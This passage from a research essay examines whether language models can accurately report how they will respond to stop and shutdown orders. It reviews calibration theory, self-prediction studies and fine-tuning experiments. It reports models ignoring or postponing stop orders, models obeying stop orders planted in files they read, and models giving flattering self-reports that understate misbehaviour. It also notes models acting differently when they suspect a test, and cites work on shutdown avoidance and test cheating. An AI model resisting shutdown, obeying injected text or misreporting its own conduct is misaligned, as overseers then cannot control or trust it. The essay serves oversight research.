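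The theorem also doesn't guarantee a low Brier score. Foster and Hart illustrate this with weather that alternates between rain and sun. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on rainy days and 0% on sunny days, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone. A model can also improve its Brier score by changing its behaviour, so a tester needs all three of Murphy's terms, with the uncertainty term measured both before and after training.

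Even resolution does not prove self-knowledge. *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* (Vovk, 2018) gives a forecasting algorithm with guarantees on calibration and on a form of resolution, without assuming anything about how the data arise. An outsider with a log of a model's stop orders could likewise learn that the destructive ones fail more often.

Later work showed that other tests have the same weakness as calibration. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) considers any test that reaches a verdict in finite time and is likely to pass a forecaster who announces the true probabilities, whatever they are. A forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the events can pass it just as reliably. Shmaya extended this result to every Borel test, a class that covers any practical rule for judging a single forecaster's record.

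These results are less discouraging for language models, because a tester can usually rule out some patterns of behaviour in advance. Pomatto (2019), in *Testable Forecasts*, works out when prior knowledge about the source of the data makes it possible to catch an ignorant forecaster. Repeated runs of one stop order on a model with frozen weights are an easy case, because they are independent draws at a fixed rate. The model has to state that rate in advance, and about 100 runs will normally expose a report of 80% when the true rate is 60%. An operator who sees each situation only once cannot check reports this way.

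Comparing forecasters can also expose an uninformative report. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a cross-calibration test by Feinberg and Stewart, which checks a forecaster's calibration separately within each group of cases to which another forecaster gives the same probability. Suppose a model reports 80% for every order, and a rival predictor correctly gives 100% to routine orders and 60% to destructive ones. The model's 80% is 20 points too high for the destructive orders, so the model fails the test.

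### When "I always defer" is true

A model that has always deferred and reports that it always will has a resolution of zero, as does a model that reports 80% for everything. The constant 80% hides real differences between orders in how often the model defers. A model that always defers has no such differences to report, so its uncertainty is zero, and resolution can never exceed uncertainty. The report "I always defer" is still useful. It helps an operator choose between this model and one that obeys destructive orders 60% of the time, provided the other model's report is equally accurate.

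Its weakness is the word "always", because the agreement covers only the situations that somebody tested. If 300 test orders all succeeded, the failure rate for orders from the same source is probably below 1%, since a higher rate would produce at least one failure about 95% of the time. This doesn't bound the failure rate for other kinds of orders, such as those that reach the model through another program or arrive while it is halfway through deleting old files.

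The model's report about a new kind of order could add something to the test results only if it depended on whatever makes the model defer, and the record cannot show whether it does. One model might work out its answer afresh for each situation and find every time that it would defer. Another might have learned to defer in the tested situations and, separately, to say "I always defer" whenever anyone asks. Both would have perfect records. Given an order it would ignore, the first might warn the operator, while the second would still say "I always defer". Tests could reveal this difference only if they included such an order.

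## What existing models say and do about correction and shutdown

Before self-prediction training, a model's account of its own behaviour reveals little about that particular model. Blandfort and Pawar tested this on twelve model configurations from six companies. Six are small or mid-sized models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without a reasoning step before it answers.

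### What models predict about themselves

None of the nine evaluations is a shutdown test. The closest ones put a model under pressure to break a rule. In one, the model is an airline's customer service agent, and a customer keeps demanding something company policy forbids. In another, the model's goals are under threat and it has a chance to blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die. Each evaluation covers several conditions, such as different scenarios or exam subjects, with a measured rate for each.

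The simplest way to get a prediction is to describe a condition and ask the model, "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you do it?" Blandfort and Pawar also showed models the exact test questions, asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" (the generic-subject question), and averaged the other models' predictions about themselves. The scores below are correlations with the measured rates, where +1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

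| What the predictor saw | Model about itself | Same question about AI agents in general | Other models about themselves, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Seeing the test questions makes predictions better, but asking the model about itself adds nothing. The gap between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be noise. The model's answers also correlate almost as well with other models' behaviour (+0.25) as with its own (+0.27). When the researchers showed a model its own measured record on other conditions, its predictions reached +0.19, while a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached +0.28 from the same record. The best predictor, at +0.53, was the average of the other models' measured rates, which uses nothing from the model being predicted.

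Weak self-prediction is unsurprising where models all behave alike, because a model has nothing distinctive to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in exam accuracy was specific to a model, compared with about 97% on the airline test. Yet even on the airline test, self-predictions made with the test material in view reached only +0.11. However, after the researchers accounted for the other models' behaviour, self-predictions based on the exact questions still added a little (+0.12). They caution that this could come from reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge.

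Asking about "you" does consistently make the answer more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave themselves rates 15 percentage points lower than they gave AI agents in general. Plain self-reports averaged 19 points below measured behaviour across all the evaluations, and were 42 points below it on PropensityBench, which tests whether an agent under mounting pressure uses a forbidden tool. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is flattering, the model rated itself above AI agents in general.

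Much of the understatement comes from models predicting that they would never misbehave. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% when only the subject of the question changed. Models tend to answer "would you" with a statement of policy ("I would not"), but they answer a question about a typical assistant with an estimate of how often the behaviour happens. Naming the misconduct in the question can lower the prediction further. In a test that rewards picking an answer the model believes is wrong, doing so reduced Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for itself from 75% to zero.

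Models are also likely to give the flattering answer when asked about shutdown, because the question names the behaviour and the better-sounding answer, "I would stop", is obvious.

### Why another test finds self-knowledge

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. On its 796-item benchmark, Introspect-Bench, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would appear about 2% of the time.

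The benchmark has four tasks. A model predicts which word it will write at a given position in its answer to a question. It predicts, without reasoning, how it will judge an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step. It reads a text it wrote and picks which of several similar prompts produced it. Finally, it writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model tries to guess the word.

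These tasks mostly concern a model's response to a single prompt that it can see, so a model asked for the third word of its answer can begin to work out the answer. Blandfort and Pawar ask models for a rate across many situations. They suggest that processing a single prompt already produces some information about the response, which a model could learn to report, while a rate across situations exists only in the weights and not in any single pass through the model.

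Naphade and colleagues also chose open-ended tasks on which eleven models gave very different outputs. This prevents a model from scoring well by giving the conventional answer, but it also gives the other models little information to work from.

The bigger difference is that Introspect-Bench has no generic-subject question. If every model, asked what another model would write, worked out what it would write itself, each would be right about itself and wrong about the others without knowing which tendencies were its own. Blandfort and Pawar saw something like this when they asked models to predict how a named model would do on particular exam questions. The predictions fitted the predictor's own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21).

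Naphade and colleagues also describe the baseline for the peer comparison inconsistently. In the text it is an average over all the other models, but in a figure caption it is an average of the best-scoring ones. The "Self Introspection" row in their main results table averages 64.2%, below five individual models, and they do not explain how it relates to the peer comparison.

Their result for GPT-5.2 bears more directly on deference because it concerns a decision made after deliberation. When the model predicted the verdict it would reach on a dilemma after reasoning, its prediction was much closer to that verdict than its immediate answer was. This is some evidence that a model can anticipate where its reasoning will lead. But no other model tried to predict GPT-5.2's verdicts in this comparison, so the result does not show that GPT-5.2 can predict them better than other models can.

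The two sets of results are compatible, and an operator could face either situation. An operator who gives the model a full transcript of its work so far, followed by a particular stop order, is asking about one response to one prompt. If the operator instead asks in the evening whether the model will stop if told to during the night, the answer is a rate across situations that neither the operator nor the model can yet describe. Plain self-reports scored only +0.04 on that kind of question.

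### What models do when told to stop

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, measure how models respond to stop orders in the middle of a task. They cut a recording of an agent's work at a chosen point, insert a stop order and record how a model responds. They tested seven models on 50 recordings from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (repairing bugs in real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks at a computer's command line) and SWE-chat (developers' actual sessions with coding agents). With six kinds of order at ten points in each recording, the design has 63,000 trials.

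The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for the order's source to be checked. Its instructions identify a trusted operator by a cryptographic key, and a controller outside the task verifies the signature on request. Postponing, refusing or carrying on with the task counts as non-compliance. The table gives the rates for each source, followed by results from Terminal-Bench 2 runs without a signature check.

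| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench 2, no check available | Planted orders obeyed, no check available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
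| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Most models nearly always comply when they can check the order, but the exceptions depend heavily on the wording. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen disobeyed 27.5% of orders that cited a production emergency but only 2.3% of those that said the task had been cancelled. On SWE-chat, it disobeyed most often, 18.2% of the time, when told simply "Stop now, please". Orders citing cancellation produced the least non-compliance in all three sources. When an order to stop followed a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget, the agent sometimes kept working instead. Kimi responded to one such warning by writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

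Some of the recorded noncompliance is a matter of scoring. On SWE-chat, a separate model labelled the reasons that models gave for not complying. In 46% of the annotated cases involving the plain order, the model had accepted the order but chosen the command for postponing. A developer would still want to fix that, but it is a different problem from a model putting its task first. On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common stated reason was that the order looked suspicious (39%), followed by the priority of the task (22%). Biyani and colleagues treat these labels as descriptions of what models wrote, not as evidence of their motives.

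It also matters whether the model can tell who sent the order. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen disobeyed 1.8% of the orders it had confirmed were genuine and 28.7% of the others. The check may not account for the whole difference, because Qwen chose when to ask for it and may have asked mainly when it was already inclined to stop. On SWE-chat, though, 61% of non-compliant responses came after a successful check, and most of those were postponements.

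The rates without a check are not strictly comparable with those from the main runs. Without the check, any reply that did not stop, postpone or refuse counted as non-compliance. In the main runs, Biyani and colleagues counted empty or malformed replies separately, as no decision. If every reply other than a registered stop counts as a failure, Qwen's failure rate on Terminal-Bench 2 is 26.1% with the check and 47.5% without, and Fable 5's is 6.1% with and 23.0% without. DeepSeek's is higher with the check, at 28.5% compared with 6.7% without. The check still seems to help most models, though by less than the headline figures suggest.

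Biyani and colleagues also hid stop orders in files and query results that the agent read while working. Nobody in authority had sent these orders, so the agent should have ignored them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely disobeyed a genuine order, also stopped for 26 of the 32 planted ones, while Qwen stopped for none. A model's statement that it would stop if told to may therefore reflect either deference or a readiness to obey any text that looks like an order.

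A smaller experiment tests whether models obey a user when disobeying would earn them more. Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026), in *The Pushback Paradox*, had twelve models play a game lasting up to fifteen rounds. In one version, a model earns fifteen marshmallows if it says "take" in the first round and three if it waits until the end, and the user orders it to wait. In the other, taking earns one marshmallow and waiting earns two, and the user orders it to take. Because the orders are opposite, a model that obeys in one version only because it prefers the ordered action would disobey in the other.

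Seven of the twelve models mostly obeyed both the order to wait and the order to take the smaller reward, and their explanations nearly always cited the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 obeyed every order to wait but refused every order to take the smaller reward. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini resisted both orders. Qwen3-30B-A3B usually waited for fourteen rounds and then took the reward in the last one, apparently because it believed the game was over. Bühler and colleagues therefore warn that low compliance does not always mean refusal.

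Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed the order to wait in one trial out of 20, and Claude Opus 4.7 obeyed it in all 20. Predicting the newer model's behaviour from the older one's would have been badly wrong, and so would predicting version 4.6's behaviour from what AI assistants usually do. Accurate self-prediction on this test would therefore require knowledge of the specific model. However, the test is only a game, with no tools and no authority beyond the user's.

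Neither Biyani and colleagues nor Bühler and colleagues asked the models to predict their own responses. Good conduct elsewhere is not a reliable sign of deference either. Claude Sonnet 5 never misbehaved in Blandfort and Pawar's blackmail evaluation, which had 24 conditions with 20 samples each. But when Biyani and colleagues gave the same model a plain stop order with no way to check the sender, it failed to stop in 44% of 50 SWE-bench tasks.

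### Why deference is hard to predict from the inside

GPT-5.6-Sol disobeyed 10 of its 3,000 stop orders on Terminal-Bench 2, a rate of 0.33%. If it had predicted "I would comply" every time, it would have been right 99.7% of the time without indicating which orders it would disobey. The 10 were four budget warnings, three announcements of a scheduled shutdown and three production emergencies, and it disobeyed none of the other three kinds of order.

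A model could use this to give a separate probability for each kind of order, but its score would barely improve. Always reporting 100% gives a Brier score of 0.00333. Reporting the exact rate for each kind, known only in hindsight, improves it to 0.00331. In the invented example of routine and destructive orders, the same change improved the score by 0.04, about 1,800 times as much.

Correlating a model's reports with its behaviour also fails when the behaviour never varies. Blandfort and Pawar had to drop nine combinations of model and evaluation because the model never misbehaved in any condition. Most of these involved Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.5. The better a model behaves, the less a tester can learn about whether its reports track its behaviour. A test that gave GPT-5.6-Sol only 300 stop orders would show no refusals more than a third of the time.

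A model's usual denial is harder to recognise as a reflex when the model is very obedient, because the denial is then nearly true. On PropensityBench, "I would not" was wrong often enough to show that it was a reflex. "I would always stop" would also be a reflex, but from GPT-5.6-Sol it would look like excellent self-knowledge. From Qwen on Terminal-Bench 2, it would be off by 27 points for orders that cite an emergency.

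A model that denies it would misbehave can still be asked which of two situations is more likely to produce the behaviour. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, this method reached a correlation of +0.22 when the model was given only descriptions, against +0.04 for direct self-reports. It reached +0.21 on PropensityBench, where the direct reports were all zero. An operator could ask which of two stop orders the model is more likely to disobey, and then test that one more heavily. The answer would still be a weak guide, and it would not show how often the model disobeys either order.

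Long tasks make prediction harder, because the model's response can depend on how far it has got. As the order moved from the first tenth of the recording to the last, DeepSeek's non-compliance on SWE-bench Verified rose from 1.6% to 6.1%, while Qwen's on Terminal-Bench 2 fell from 21.6% to 2.9%. A model that has to answer before starting must predict both the state of its work when the order arrives and its response to that state. Blandfort and Pawar make a similar point about their own agent evaluations, in which the model saw only the opening of the task when it made its prediction. A poor score might therefore reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long interaction as well as a lack of self-knowledge.

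A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. In the marshmallow game, Claude Opus 4.6 refused the order to wait 19 times, and in 11 of those it called the instruction a test or an attempt at manipulation. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each shutdown transcript came from an evaluation. The estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 they gave transcripts of genuine use. These scores reflect how the transcripts look to an outside reader, and the model receiving the order may have noticed more or less.

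Suppose a model obeys 99% of stop orders in tests it can recognise as tests and 90% in real work. If it truthfully reports 90%, a tester will wrongly conclude that it underestimates its obedience. Training it to match the measured rate would then push its accurate report towards 99%, and the operator would lose the only warning that it obeys less often in real work.

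## Fine-tuning on a fixed record of the model's own behaviour

Training on a fixed record gives a model no reward for changing how it acts, so any change in its behaviour has to come through the weights that its reports and actions share. Only experiments can show how large that side effect is. The experiments so far tested word choice, exam answers and a habit of saying yes, which are very different from responding to stop orders, but they measured both the reports and the behaviour.

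### Predicting single answers

The method comes from Binder and colleagues, who labelled 30,000 examples with properties of the model's own answers. They collected the answers at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next word. The model then had to predict each property without writing out any reasoning.

Before training, the models were about as accurate as a predictor that always guesses the most common answer. On the held-out datasets, training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%, Llama 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5% and GPT-3.5's from 16.3% to 37.3%.

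A rise like this could come from better reports or from behaviour that had become easier to predict. To separate the two, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model's advantage came only from its training examples, the second model should predict it equally well. But GPT-4o predicted Llama 70B with only 31.8% accuracy, while Llama predicted itself with 48.5%. Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4%. Because each model predicted itself better than the other did, a difference in capability does not explain the advantage. More data did not close the gap either. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. For GPT-3.5, the advantage was only 0.8 points.

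The comparison also guards against drift. Fine-tuning had slightly changed the first model's behaviour, so Binder and colleagues trained the second model on the behaviour of the fine-tuned first model and scored both against that. Their entropy check rules out the possibility that accuracy rose only because the trained models gave a narrower range of answers, but it can't detect a model whose answers became more conventional while staying as varied. Comparison with the second model helps here, because conventional behaviour should be easy for another model to predict, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour poorly even with thousands of examples.

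The second model may have been at a disadvantage, though, because its training questions also asked what "you" would answer. GPT-4o was therefore learning to answer "you" questions with facts about Llama. When a commenter asked about this under the authors' forum post, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, the authors replied that they had assumed it would not matter after enough examples but had not tested it.

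Calibration improved as well. On a task about naming animals, the average error between the spread of Llama's predictions and the spread of its answers fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after it trained on its own behaviour. Training another model to predict Llama reduced the error only to 21.3. Llama's improvement is surprising because each label was its single most likely answer and did not show how likely that answer was. The predictions also matched the second and third most likely answers. Llama improved less on other properties.

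Suppose a developer builds a record in the same way for the model that obeys routine stop orders every time and destructive ones 60% of the time. Obeying is the most likely response to both, so every label is "yes, I would stop", and a model that learned only the labels would report 100% for both. If the calibration result carried over, the model would instead say yes to the destructive orders in about 60% of runs. A developer who didn't want to depend on that could sample the behaviour many times and train on the measured rate.

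The clearest failure was on a behaviour closer to deference. Binder and colleagues found that models could not detect a bias towards particular opinions in their own answers. The trained models also struggled to predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They did not consistently improve on broader tests of self-knowledge or on coordinating with copies of themselves.

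### Whether the trained model only answers the quoted question

Several commenters on the forum post doubted that the training had taught the model to introspect. They thought it learns to ignore the words "if you were asked" and answer the question. Asked for the second letter of its response to "Laos, Peru, Fiji", it would work out that the next country is Togo and give "o". Another model would be worse at predicting this response because it would have named a different country. One commenter compared this to fitting two kinds of statistical model to two halves of a dataset, where the two fits of the same kind will resemble each other most but nobody would call them introspective.

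The authors accepted that the hypothetical wording might not matter, but argued that the model still has to produce its own response internally and work out a property of it in one step, and that the result is a fact about the model that its training data do not contain. They also pointed out that untrained models do badly at this, which would be odd if the question were only a rephrasing. The sceptics replied that untrained models try to do something more complicated with the hypothetical and get confused.

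An experiment by Naphade and colleagues fits the sceptics' account. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to use randomly assigned first or second words in its answers to 500 questions. The training included no questions about the model itself, but afterwards the model was better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?". They conclude that models come to answer a question about their response to a prompt with the answer to the prompt itself. The test was easy, since they limited the model's output to the 50 possible words and it only had to recall a word it had just learned to give.

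This dispute need not matter to an operator who wants to know whether a particular stop order will work. If the model reads a transcript and a stop order, works out what it would do and reports that, the report is useful whatever the process is called. Its reports should also stay accurate when its behaviour changes. Binder and colleagues tested this on a GPT-4o model that had already been trained to predict itself. They changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it on questions about its new behaviour. On held-out prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%.

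Those averages cover properties with many possible values. Whether an answer takes a given ethical stance is a yes-or-no property, so if the behaviour has changed, a prediction must match either the old answer or the new one. On that property, 76% of predictions matched the new answer and 24% the old, where guessing would give 50% each. The reports clearly moved with the behaviour, but not completely. Whether a model would stop is also a yes-or-no question.

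### Predicting general rates

An operator planning an overnight run doesn't know the exact wording of a stop order in advance, so they need to know how often the model defers across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar tried to train models to predict this kind of rate directly. They needed a behaviour on which models differ, since a model can otherwise score well by describing the average assistant. They used a large set of yes-or-no questions from Anthropic in 151 categories, each about some trait or opinion. The answer that expresses the trait is "yes" for some questions and "no" for others. They measured how much more often a model expressed the trait when doing so meant saying yes. If it does so 70% of the time when the answer is "yes" and 50% when the answer is "no", the gap is 20 points. These gaps differ from model to model, unlike plain rates of agreement, which are similar.

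To make the training examples, the researchers grouped similar questions within each category, showed the model a few questions from a group without naming the category, and asked how many of 100 such questions it would answer yes to. The label was the model's own measured rate, such as 83. They trained four models for one round and tested them on 40 held-out categories. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured gaps. The final column gives the drift, which is how much the model's own gap moved (0.10 is 10 percentage points).

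| Model | Untrained model and its behaviour | Trained model and its re-measured behaviour | Trained model and its old behaviour | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

Every model learned to predict itself better, including on kinds of question it had not trained on. Every model's behaviour also changed, even though the training was not meant to change it and the labels were accurate. Llama's behaviour shifted by 27 points in a single round, which would be alarming if the behaviour were obedience to stop orders.

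Blandfort and Pawar conclude that how well one round of fine-tuning works depends on how much the model's behaviour drifts. They say Gemma's behaviour barely changed, so it nearly reached a fixed point, where a model's reports match its current behaviour, while Llama's changed a lot, so its reports partly describe its old behaviour. Their own figures support this only loosely. Llama's trained reports fit its new behaviour (+0.93) better than the old behaviour that supplied the labels (+0.74). The +0.93 also comes from a smaller sample of 100 questions, and the extra noise should have lowered it. Qwen's reports are the ones that seem to describe old behaviour, at +0.95 for the old and +0.85 for the new. DeepSeek drifted least but ended with the weakest self-prediction.

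Llama's result resembles Guo and colleagues' finding that explanations tracked a model's current behaviour better than the training labels did. By contrast, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report the activity of their own neurons. When training changed that activity, the reports matched the stored values from before training slightly better than the new values. Trained reports can therefore keep up with changes in the model or fall behind them, and four models are too few to say which to expect.

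Correlations can also hide an error that an operator would care about. If a model's gap rose by 27 points in every category and its reports stayed the same, the correlation would not change, but every report would be 27 points too low. Llama's behaviour cannot have shifted so evenly, or its reports would have fitted the old and new behaviour equally well. But the study gives only correlations for this part of the experiment, so it doesn't show how many points off the trained reports were.

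### The direction of the drift

Llama's reports agree closely with its new behaviour, but the measurements do not establish that the behaviour shifted to match its predictions. The drift column gives the size of the change but not its direction, so it cannot show whether the behaviour moved toward those predictions or away from them.

There is also a reason to doubt that predictions become self-fulfilling in this kind of training. When the record is accurate, the trained prediction matches the model's initial behaviour, so any drift moves away from the prediction. A self-fulfilling shift needs a prediction that was wrong at the start. That could happen in held-out situations, where the model extends what it learned to cases that nobody measured. Suppose the model learns that it obeys 100% of routine orders and 60% of destructive ones, and guesses 80% for orders that arrive during a software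 update, when it actually obeys half of them. If its obedience to those orders then rose toward 80%, the prediction might have caused the rise. To find out, a tester would have to compare the model's prediction for each kind of order with its behaviour before and after training.

### Subtracting what an outsider would gain

Fine-tuning can also make a model's reports more accurate without changing them, by moving its behaviour toward that of other models. Suppose a model obeys cancellation orders 70% of the time and emergency orders 90% of the time, while most other models obey them 95% and 75% of the time. When asked about itself, it reports the typical figures of 95% and 75%, which wrongly imply that it obeys cancellation orders more often than emergency orders. If fine-tuning makes its behaviour typical, the same figures become correct, although the model has learned nothing about itself.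 A prediction based only on how other models behave would become correct too.

Blandfort and Pawar therefore measure how much fine-tuning improves both the model's reports about itself and the cross-model predictor, which is the average of other models' measured rates. If this predictor gets better, the model's behaviour must have become more typical. They subtract the second improvement from the first and treat the remainder as the gain in self-knowledge.

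They applied this to DiscrimEval, which was not used in training and tests whether a model's decisions about people depend on their demographic group. The correlation rose by 0.408 for Gemma's self-reports and by 0.119 for the cross-model predictor, a difference of 0.289. The difference was 0.135 for DeepSeek, 0.092 for Llama and 0.065 for Qwen.

The researchers also trained Llama as Binder and colleagues had, on properties of single answers. Its reports about its rates on DiscrimEval improved, but the cross-model predictor improved by almost exactly as much, so all of the apparent gain came from the model's behaviour becoming easier for anyone to predict. A raw before-and-after comparison would have wrongly suggested that the training had produced self-knowledge. This result does not refute the original experiment, which tested single answers and used the second model as a control.

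The subtraction is a rough measure. DeepSeek's self-reports barely improved (+0.040), and most of its remainder comes from the cross-model predictor getting worse (−0.095). Its reports did not get worse as its behaviour became less typical, which may be worth something but is different from what Gemma achieved. In another run, Llama's behaviour moved so far from the other models' that the cross-model correlation fell from +0.70 to +0.53, and Blandfort and Pawar considered the remainder uninterpretable. The Llama and Qwen results also come from measurements that a fuller table in the same appendix omits as too noisy to score. The evidence of a real gain is strong only for Gemma.

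Gemma's gain was larger when each training label was the difference between the model's own rate of saying yes and the average rate of other models. A label of −17 meant that the model said yes 17 fewer times per 100 questions than the other models' average. A model cannot learn such labels by describing the average assistant. Gemma's remainder on DiscrimEval rose to 0.403, but DeepSeek's was slightly negative (−0.042) and Llama's stayed small (0.108).

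Gemma's self-reports improved little outside DiscrimEval. After training on rates, they became more misleading on the test of whether it drops a correct answer under pushback, going from −0.11 to −0.34, and they hardly changed on exam accuracy. PropensityBench, the forbidden-tool test, comes closest to deference in this group. Gemma's self-reports on it stayed at zero, while Llama's rose from zero to +0.35 after the same training. But when the researchers showed the models the exact scenarios, Llama's predictions fell from +0.51 to −0.13 after training, while Gemma's rose from +0.12 to +0.72.

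### Single answers and general rates do not transfer

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model that learns to predict its answers to particular prompts can combine those predictions to estimate its general tendencies. They trained four models on about 30,000 single-answer questions, then asked them for rates on the other evaluations. The last two columns show average correlations with the measured rates.

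| Model | Accuracy on single answers | Always guessing the most common answer | Rates, from a description | Rates, from the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 43.2% | +0.18 → +0.19 | +0.45 → +0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 42.6% | +0.13 → +0.20 | +0.23 → +0.24 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 38.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 | +0.20 → +0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 38.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 | +0.40 → +0.33 |

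The first column replicates the central result of Binder and colleagues on newer models, with large gains on held-out categories, but the rates hardly moved. The last column is more discouraging, because the researchers asked about each test question separately and averaged the predictions. An operator might hope to use the same method, with a hundred concrete cases, to estimate how often a model will ignore stop orders overnight. On this evidence, single-answer training would not noticeably improve that estimate.

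Training on rates improved the model's reports of its own gap on new categories, but did not consistently improve them when the model could see the exact test questions. Blandfort and Pawar call this pattern grain-locking. Training at one level of generality improves predictions only at that level, and there mostly for the families of question used in training. They suspect that no single pass through the model contains a general rate. If so, training can only make the model memorise rates family by family, but they did not look inside the models to check this.

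For deference, the pattern implies that a developer could not train a model to predict its answers on questionnaires, which are easy to run, and expect accurate reports of how it responds to stop orders. The training would need measured responses to stop orders of the kind the operator will give, and the difficulty of measuring those was a main reason for asking the model.

### The missing experiment on deference

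Three searches in December 2026, two of arXiv and one of the wider web, turned up no study that trains a model on predictions of its own deference. One may exist that the searches missed. The neighbouring work supplies parts of such a study without putting them together:

- Biyani and colleagues measured thousands of responses to stop orders, which could serve as labels, but did not train models to predict them.
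- *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, that makes a fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning changed it. A typical answer would be that it has become more likely to agree with the user's stated opinion.
- *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) changes the deference itself. In its experiment with language models, a monitor shuts the model down if it detects an intention to cheat on a coding test. Prompting the models with a goal rewritten to accept shutdown stopped them from trying to avoid it, though the goal still led them to cheat.
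- *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes shutdown avoidance among the behaviours it studies. It defines this as arguing against the shutdown or replacement of an AI system with reasonable-sounding objections, such as transition risks or sunk costs.

The last definition shows how much a record of deference could leave out. If the record covers only whether a model stopped when told to, a model counts as obedient even if it first wrote three paragraphs on why stopping would be a mistake. A model trained on that record would learn to report that it defers. This report would be accurate about whether the model stops, but it would still surprise the person who gave the order.

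A very obedient model, such as GPT-5.6-Sol, would also learn little from this training, because nearly every label in its record would be the same. A developer could include more of the orders that the model disobeys, but the training mix would then differ from the cases the model meets in use, where its reports could be miscalibrated.

The size of the drift is also unknown. The figures of 4 to 27 points come from four models after one round, and they concern a habit of saying yes to questionnaire items. Obedience to stop orders might move less, because developers have trained it more heavily, or more, because the training examples would be about obedience itself. If the side effect were as large as Llama's, a model that obeyed 95% of destructive orders before learning to describe itself could obey fewer than 70% afterwards, and its developers would have to run the stop orders again to find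 out.

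## Fine-tuning on reports while holding behaviour in place

One round of fine-tuning on an accurate record changed Llama's behaviour by 27 points, so a developer may want to correct a model's reports without changing anything else. The usual method is to add a KL penalty to the training loss. The penalty grows as the model's answers to ordinary prompts differ more from those it gave before training.

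### The KL penalty

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Let P be the probability that the original model gives to a possible next word, and Q the probability that the model in training gives to it. The divergence is

D = Σ P log(P/Q),

where the sum runs over all possible words. D is zero when the two models agree. For a destructive stop order that the original model obeys 60% of the time, D is 0.01 if obedience falls to 53% and 0.56 if it rises to 95%.

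Swapping P and Q gives a different penalty. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) puts the trained model's probabilities first, while Guo and colleagues put the original model's first. Suppose training raises a model's rate of disobeying routine orders from one in a thousand to one in twenty. The penalty is 0.046 with the original model first and 0.148 with the trained model first. Because the penalty with the trained model first is larger when a model starts doing something it almost never did before, it might suit a developer who mainly fears new kinds of disobedience.

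Guo and colleagues minimise the sum

−log(probability of the recorded explanation) + λD,

with the first term averaged over questions about the model's behaviour and the second over the prompts that produced that behaviour. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. At zero this is ordinary fine-tuning, and in most of their experiments λ is 1.

The penalty steers training towards weight changes that correct the report without moving the behaviour much, so it helps only if such changes exist. In the earlier invented example, correcting the report to 60% lowered obedience to 53%. If the report and the behaviour always move together, training with a penalty of weight 1 would settle at a report of 61% and obedience of 53%, which is hardly any better.

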